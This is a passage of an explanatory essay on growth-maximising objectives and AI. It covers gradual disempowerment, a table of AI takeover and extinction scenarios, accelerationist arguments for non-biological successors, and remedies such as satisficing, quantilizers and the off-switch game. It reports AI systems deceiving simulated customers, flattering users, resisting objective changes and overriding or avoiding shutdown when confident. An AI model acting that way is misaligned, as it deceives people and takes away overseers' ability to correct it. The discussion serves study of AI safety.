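The state might not continue to enforce such promises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden AI takeover. People influence these systems through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems rely on human labour and thinking. Replacing that labour and thinking with AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

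A government funded by income taxes has a reason to want healthy, educated workers. It also needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to carry out orders. Suppose a school costs 10 million dollars and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by 50 million. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back 15 million, so the school pays for itself. If machines do all the work and the pupils never earn anything, the government gets nothing back. It might still build the school because it cares about children or fears losing an election. Some oil-funded states already show how governments can become less responsive when they don't depend on taxing their citizens. Norway, which is rich and has strong democratic institutions, is an exception.

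The losses could reinforce each other. As more income goes to the owners of AI, they can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour automation, and AI-generated media could make those rules seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of society, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The 50-year example of wealth and land shows how relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment when something people need is in fixed supply.

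In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives, and that the future could branch or reverse instead of following one trend.

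This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. But many successful protest movements relied on powers that automation would weaken. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protests sometimes succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions still need people. Jedlička's point about anticipation is encouraging because people who see the loss coming could act before they lose their bargaining power. But they could also fail to agree on what to do, or back leaders who make the conflict worse.

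### Growth after an AI takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers the more extreme possibility that AI systems take over the important decisions altogether. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would push firms and armies towards this, because slow human decisions would hold back anyone who insisted on them. In their model, explosive growth requires full automation, and full automation includes management and politics. The paper compares these outcomes:

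| Scenario | What happens to growth | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes able to do all valuable work | It continues at about today's pace | They face no risk of this kind |
| AI can do all valuable work but people keep control | It rises, but human decisions limit it | They face no risk from a takeover |
| AI takes over with the right goals and can correct them | It reaches perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year | They survive and share the gains |
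| AI takes over and doesn't value people | Output grows, but consists of things people can't use | They die almost at once |
| The AI's goal leaves out a necessity, such as fresh water | It is fast | They die once the AI can divert that necessity |
| The AI's goal includes something lethal, such as an addictive drug | It is fast | They die once the AI makes enough of it |
| Growth has dangerous side effects that the AI ignores | It is fast | Their risk of extinction rises as consumption grows |
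| The AI runs everything and then stops working | It collapses | They have to rebuild, and may not survive |

In the fourth scenario, the economy would succeed by its own measure. For instance, the system might maximise paperclips and use up the energy and materials people need to live. The fifth scenario extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes to a growing economy, and shows that the harm can come late. If the AI first needs to invent a way to do without fresh water, people might live in increasing comfort for decades before it finds one.

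After a takeover, people need the AI to have the right goals at the start and to be corrigible, which here means that it can revise those goals as new facts emerge. If p₃ is the chance that the goals are wrong at the start and p₄ is the chance that a system with the right goals can't correct them later, the chance of disaster is:

p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each is 30 per cent, the total is 51 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate either.

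Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest immediate risk of extinction worth taking for growth of 30 per cent a year. With a curvature of 2 and a 3 per cent discount rate, it is about one in 100,000. This is far stricter than Jones's limits for the same curvature, and much of the difference comes from how they set the zero point of utility. Their results imply that people today consume roughly 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, so consuming more would add almost nothing to their utility. If people consumed ten times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 5.5 per cent. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's own limit is 45 per cent. Because the limits depend so heavily on these assumptions, the list of scenarios is more useful than the exact limits.

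The model also assumes that a single AI system ends up in charge and that nobody can reverse the takeover. If several systems competed, or people kept control of power stations and courts, some of these outcomes would be less likely.

### Intelligence as the goal

Nearly everyone discussed so far would regard a thriving economy without people as a disaster, but some effective accelerationists would not. Their movement began online in 2022, and many of its members expect faster technology to make people rich. But its founders, who wrote under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, also said that they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

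Accelerationists argue from physics that matter supplied with energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more of it, and that life, markets and technology are successive examples. In their view, intelligence speeds this up by finding new sources of energy and new uses for it, and the growth of intelligence produced everything people now value. They think it would be parochial to insist that this growth stop with one species, and few people regret that earlier apes gave way to humans. If future minds can understand more, create more and spread to other stars, where people would struggle to live, it could matter more that they exist than whether they are biological. Accelerationists also argue that attempts to control this process would concentrate power in a few governments and companies, which they consider a greater danger than AI.

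Many philosophers accept part of this position, that a mind's material doesn't determine its moral worth. A utilitarian who counts total wellbeing could also prefer a vast population of happy machines to a smaller one of people. The argument from physics is much weaker. Even if matter tends towards using more energy, that doesn't make the tendency good, any more than an epidemic's tendency to spread makes it good.

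Whether the machines would have experiences also matters. Korinek points out that a machine doesn't need consciousness to absorb resources. An economy could therefore use ever more energy and solve ever harder problems without containing anyone whose life went well or badly. Accelerationists who value intelligence for itself can accept that outcome, unlike those who value it for the rich lives it makes possible. Even if the machines were conscious and happy, the people who lost their food and land to them would still have a valid complaint.

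## Alternatives to maximising one quantity

An optimiser that pursues growth or happiness alone can take the resources people live on, because nothing in its objective prevents this. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed putting limits around the objective, replacing it with several targets, or letting people correct it later.

### Growth within limits

The smallest change is to keep growth as the objective but forbid certain ways of achieving it. Cowen does this with human rights, and a guaranteed income or a reserve of farmland would work the same way. Nozick called such limits side constraints, which differ from goals with a large weight. If a planner treats an eviction as equivalent to a billion dollars of lost output, a project worth two billion justifies an eviction. A side constraint forbids the planner from evicting anyone, whatever the project is worth, even if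 evicting one family would stop somebody else from evicting two.

Limits on maximising output protect people when meeting their needs adds nothing to output, and they may reduce output less than expected. Suppose output is proportional to land raised to the power 0.3, and a law reserves a fifth of all land for homes and food crops. Even if the reserved land added nothing to output, output would fall by about 6.5 per cent. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would recover that loss in a little over three years.

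Rights are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Any dam might kill someone, so a planner that could never risk a death could build almost nothing. The law could instead forbid any project with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. But a hundred independent projects with a 1 per cent risk each would all pass, and together they would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one death. A planner could also split a forbidden project with a 10 per cent risk into eleven permitted ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which risks to count together, and an optimiser would look for the grouping that best suited its plans.

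Guarantees can also lose value as prices rise. A guaranteed income of 1,000 dollars a month stops protecting tenants once rents reach 1,000 dollars, so a guarantee has to keep pace with the price of land and energy.

### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. O'Neill and colleagues want AI systems and economies to work this way. A satisficing system, as they mean it, would have to reach several thresholds at once rather than meet a minimum and then stop. A surplus of one thing could not make up for a shortage of another, and the system would not push any single objective to the extreme.

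In the earlier example, machines and food share 100 units of a resource. If people need at least 20 units of food and the economy needs at least 40 machines, a satisficing system could accept any division with 40 to 80 machines. Whichever division it chose, people's utility would be at least 7.4, close to the best possible 7.8.

O'Neill and colleagues base the thresholds on the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social foundation of things everyone needs, such as health and education, and its outer ring is an ecological ceiling on pressures such as climate change and water use. A society should aim for the space between them. Humanity currently exceeds seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

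O'Neill and colleagues also use the Doughnut to assess a hypothetical future with AI. In their scenario, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. AI also reduces pressure on land but adds to climate change and water use. Most of these effects would not be visible in a GDP figure.

They find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI system told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. That seems right for the needs the Doughnut lists, but a minimum for each person doesn't settle how many people there should be. A smaller population is easier to feed and uses fewer resources, so a powerful system might meet every threshold by reducing the population. Satisficing also gives no guidance when no available plan meets all the thresholds, as is the case today.

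Another problem, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*, is that a system told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might keep using resources to count and recount. A system told to make sure everyone has enough could also keep checking, so its designers would have to specify how certain it must be.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact version in 2016, called a quantilizer. It starts from the plans a person might ordinarily choose, ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was originally. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan at most once in 100,000 choices. A maximiser would pick a catastrophic plan every time if that plan had the highest score. The quantilizer gives up the best plans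 in exchange, and the risk still adds up with repeated use.

### Caps on energy and materials

O'Neill and colleagues propose legal caps on energy and material use rather than relying on AI systems to restrain themselves. For AI, this could mean limits on data centres' electricity or on developers' computing power. Caps are meant to counter the rebound effect, in which people use more of something once it becomes more efficient. Suppose new chips halve the electricity a data centre needs for each answer, and the lower price leads people to ask three times as many questions, so total electricity use rises by half. With a cap at the old level, people could still get twice as many answers as before.

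A tax on environmental damage is the main alternative. Users who value AI most can pay the tax and keep using AI, but nobody knows in advance how much electricity they will use.

An energy cap protects the grid better than it limits what AI systems can do. O'Neill and colleagues themselves estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024. If that continued, a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity could do almost 40 times as much computing after ten years. A national cap might also just move data centres abroad.

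### Whether a growth economy builds growth-seeking AI

O'Neill and colleagues claim that training AI on the idea of endless growth could produce a superintelligence that treats people as "little more than additional resources". But companies train AI systems on measurable and commercially useful goals, not on growth itself, so whether the claim holds depends on how much those goals reward profit or expansion.

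Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure affects training. El and Zou's models learned to deceive simulated customers, and OpenAI's use of approval ratings probably helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Neither case involved a system that pursued growth. The claim also implies that systems built outside a growth-seeking economy would be safer, but O'Neill and colleagues don't compare the two. Mao's planners set output targets with terrible results, even though they had no shareholders. A charity's AI system told only to maximise vaccinations would also have a reason to take resources from everything else.

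A weaker but more convincing claim is that a growth-seeking economy makes developers more likely to choose objectives that bring in money and to release systems before they understand them. Changing the economy could reduce both dangers without making it easier to write a complete objective.

### The dispute over post-growth research

The policies also depend on a disputed field, degrowth research. Degrowth usually means a planned reduction of production and resource use in rich countries. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and Van den Bergh, 2024) examined 561 studies with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in their titles. Almost 90 per cent offered opinions rather than analysis, and just over 5 per cent analysed quantitative data. Few examined public support, and most of those concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

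Researchers in the field reacted angrily. Giorgos Kallis called the review "a bad-faith hit piece". Parrique, an economist who defends degrowth, finds three main flaws in its method, starting with how it selected studies. A search of titles would miss a careful study of resource caps that never used the word "degrowth". Lauer, Capellán-Pérez and Wergles found 75 studies published between 2000 and 2023 that modelled degrowth or post-growth policies. Quantitative work therefore does exist, but that doesn't resolve the doubts about public support.

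Growth also makes it easier to help the poor without taking from anyone else. If the poorest fifth of a country receives 5 per cent of its income, doubling their income costs another 5 per cent of national income. An economy growing at 2 per cent could provide that from about two and a half years of growth. Without growth, the money has to come from people who already have it, and they may vote against giving it up. Van den Bergh prefers what he calls "agrowth", in which governments ignore GDP and neither seek nor avoid growth.

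### A dashboard instead of a number

Governments could keep GDP but watch other things beside it. The dashboard proposed by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP has 31 indicators in four groups:

| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care |
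| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

Reporting several indicators separately makes it harder to overlook the harm that growth does. If longer working hours raise output but leave people lonely, one figure improves and another gets worse. Governments may find out late, though, because GDP figures come out every quarter, while several of the other indicators are currently published two to four years after the period they describe.

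A planner could avoid trade-offs between indicators by accepting only policies that worsen none of them, but this would block most policies. If a policy had a 5 per cent chance of worsening each of the 31 indicators, independently of the others, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of worsening none. To choose among policies that improve some indicators and worsen others, the planner needs to weight the indicators.

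The UN group describes several sources of weights. Statisticians can derive them from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgements involved. They can weight everything equally, as the UN's Human Development Index does, though the group calls this "essentially arbitrary". They can ask experts or the public, whose answers depend on who takes part and how the question is put. Or they can infer weights from people's preferences, which are hard to measure.

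One headline figure the group considered is household income adjusted for inequality. For illustration, take the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything, and multiply average income by:

(1 − country's Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

With a reference Gini of 0.36, a country with an average income of 30,000 dollars and a Gini of 0.30 scores about 32,800. A less equal country with an average income of 34,000 dollars and a Gini of 0.42 scores about 30,800. If statisticians care less about inequality and use the square root of the adjustment, the second country scores higher with the same incomes and Ginis, at about 32,400 to 31,400.

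The group also considered an index that starts from this adjusted income and lowers it when health or environmental quality falls below a benchmark, such as the median. An optimiser given this index would have a reason to raise health to the benchmark but no further, and would then concentrate on income. The group did not agree on a headline figure.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments began discussing the report in May 2026. Spain, which was helping to lead the talks, circulated a paper in September after more than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors had sent comments for it. According to the United Nations (2026), opinion is still divided on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index. The talks resume on 10 November, led by Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

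In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) warns that the process may take years. He says the expert group also failed to agree on how to measure countries' effects on each other. Without such a measure, a country could improve the results on its own dashboard by moving polluting factories abroad. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reports that some people had hoped for a single index and that a UN official suggested one could come later.

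Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators. The practical test will be whether finance ministries reject profitable projects that score badly on such indicators.

### Holding omitted attributes constant

All the proposals so far require people to choose good targets or limits in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for ways to make an incomplete objective safe. In their model, an optimiser drives every attribute the objective omits to its lowest level, so their first remedy is to prevent the optimiser from changing those attributes.

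Under this rule, the designer chooses an objective that correctly measures the value of the included attributes when all others stay fixed. Since the others cannot change, every rise in the score is an equal rise in what people value, and the optimiser can run indefinitely without doing harm.

In the example of the system that ranks posts, this safety keeps the total at 16, when the best possible is 20. The four attributes already use the whole resource, so if content diversity and community wellbeing must stay at 7, revenue and engagement can't rise above 1. The rule allows more progress when some resources are unused.

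It is also hard to carry out without a full list of what people value. Researchers have tried limiting a system's overall effect on the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain difficult.

### Updating the objective before the system has moved far

The other remedy is to check the results at regular intervals and either change the objective or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that checking alone guarantees nothing. Between checks, a system could destroy much of a community's wellbeing to gain a tiny amount of revenue. If people must prepare for that, their safest choice is to switch the system off immediately and gain nothing.

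Theorem 3 applies to an efficient system, meaning one that wastes nothing and takes from an omitted attribute only to raise one in the objective. Under the theorem, if the designer includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently add the most utility for the resource they use, small efficient increases in the score will make people better off. As the system changes the world, other attributes become more sensitive, and the designer has to update the objective.

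The system must not move too far between checks. In the ranking example, revenue and engagement start with the highest sensitivity because they are so low. Suppose both rise by one point a month. A designer who checks every month can stop the system when both reach 5 and the total peaks at 20. A designer who checks every three months first sees them at 4, with a total of 19.7, and reasonably lets the system continue. By the next check, both are at 7 and the total has fallen back to 16.

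The second designer could change the objective to diversity and wellbeing and try to undo the damage. That would work in the model, and OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But some losses, such as extinction, are permanent, and a better ranking may not bring back the users who made the community worth joining once they have left.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the designer includes only the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others constant. In the example, the system could first balance revenue against diversity until both are at 5, then do the same with engagement and wellbeing, bringing the total to 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges on the best outcome in their model if further increases in an attribute bring suitably diminishing gains and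 require suitably increasing resources.

The people who update the objective need to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those they left out of it. They must notice changes in time, so indicators that arrive years late would be little use for a fast system. They must also still be able to change the objective, which an optimiser may have an incentive to prevent. For example, a system rewarded for revenue will usually earn less revenue after its designers change its objective to something else.

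### Systems uncertain about what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues against giving AI systems fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because a person trying to switch it off is evidence that it has made a mistake.

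Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors made this precise in 2017 in a model called the off-switch game. A system is considering an action with unknown value U to a person. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of:

E[max(U, 0)]

This is never worse than acting without asking or switching off, because the person will allow the action only if it is good.

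Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, while waiting for people to decide is worth 6 if they always decide correctly. If they decide wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. If they decide wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 1, which is worse than acting.

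In this example, the system does better by waiting only while people's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. That chance may fall as the system learns more. A system 99 per cent sure that its action is good would override anyone who makes mistakes more than 1 per cent of the time. Overriding people would be helpful if the system understood what they want, but dangerous if it were confident and wrong.

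The philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI system might not value learning about people's preferences, or might not expect to learn their real preferences by deferring to them. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Russell and several co-authors considered systems that know things people don't. For example, someone who can't see that a bridge is about to collapse might switch off the system that is closing it to traffic. The paper shows that even a system that shares a perfectly rational person's goals will sometimes avoid being switched off, and that giving the two a limited way to communicate can make the system defer less often.

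A system also needs a theory of how behaviour reveals preferences. If it assumes that people choose whatever is best for them, it will infer that gamblers want to lose money and that people who have given up hope of schooling don't want any. Uncertainty about the objective protects people only if the system's theory doesn't rule out their actual preferences.

### Objectives chosen by vote

Russell's machines still have to decide what to do when people want different things. In 2022, Raphael Koster and others, mostly at DeepMind, tested voting as a way to settle such disagreements in an experiment they called Democratic AI.

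Participants played an online investment game in groups of four. One player received 10 coins in each round, while the others often received fewer. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people had played and voted. They then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred.

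The following example compares three rules. One player has 10 coins and contributes 5 to the fund. The other three have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| How the rule divides the fund | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of their own coins each player contributed | 8.9 | 7.8 |

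The AI's rule was closest to the third, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won a majority against each of the three rival rules. The researchers hadn't told the system to favour equality or punish people who contributed little, but it developed a rule that did both and that voters liked.

Under the third rule in the example, the richer player ends with fewer coins than they started with, and the other three can outvote them every time. That may be fair when the richer player's extra coins came from luck, but the main danger is that the same method would let a majority vote to take a minority's homes. A system that maximises votes therefore still needs rights that voters can't override.

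Majority preferences can also be circular. If one voter ranks parks above roads above schools, another roads above schools above parks, and a third schools above parks above roads, then a majority prefers parks to roads, roads to schools, and schools to parks. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. An AI system rewarded for winning might persuade voters instead of serving them, as happened in El and Zou's simulated campaigns.

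In a 2024 follow-up, Koster and others trained an AI system to share out a common resource that would run out unless people gave enough back. The system's objective was the players' total return instead of their votes. The system gave generously when there was plenty and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much for themselves. Players earned more than under the standard rules, and their gains were roughly equal. The researchers then used what they had learned to write a simpler rule that people could understand, which worked about as well and was more popular with players.

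These experiments involved a few players and small sums of money. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a much larger system, in which advanced AI tools set out sustainable policies and citizens choose between them by direct vote. The designers of those tools would have a lot of power, because people can't vote for a policy that the tools leave out.

### Restraint and competition

Each of these proposals requires somebody to give something up. A satisficing system leaves resources unused, a system that waits for people's decisions is slower, and a company that reviews its system every month falls behind one that doesn't. If a system stops at 80 machines and leaves 20 units of the resource alone, a rival that maximises machines can take those units and would then be in a stronger position to take the rest of the resource.

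Two companies can be trapped in this way even if both would prefer to be careful. Suppose each earns 50 if both are careful, but only 30 if both are careless, because accidents reduce their earnings. If only one is careful, it earns 20 and its rival earns 80. Whatever one company does, the other earns more by being careless, so both end up with 30. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race of this kind between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's progress.

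O'Neill and colleagues propose turning leading AI companies into collectively owned non-profits to reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI's history suggests this isn't enough. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars to compete. O'Neill and colleagues also see a strong argument for national or international control of AI development. National control could replace competition between companies with competition between governments. An international project would avoid that only if the most capable countries joined.

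Companies that show restraint don't always lose to less careful competitors. Customers may pay more for a system that does what they meant, and courts can make careless companies pay for the harm they do. Laws can also remove the advantage of carelessness. If every dye works on a river has to clean its water, cloth costs a little more everywhere and no owner loses orders to a dirtier neighbour. A government can impose such a rule on its own companies, but for AI it would also need other governments to do the same and a way to check that they had.
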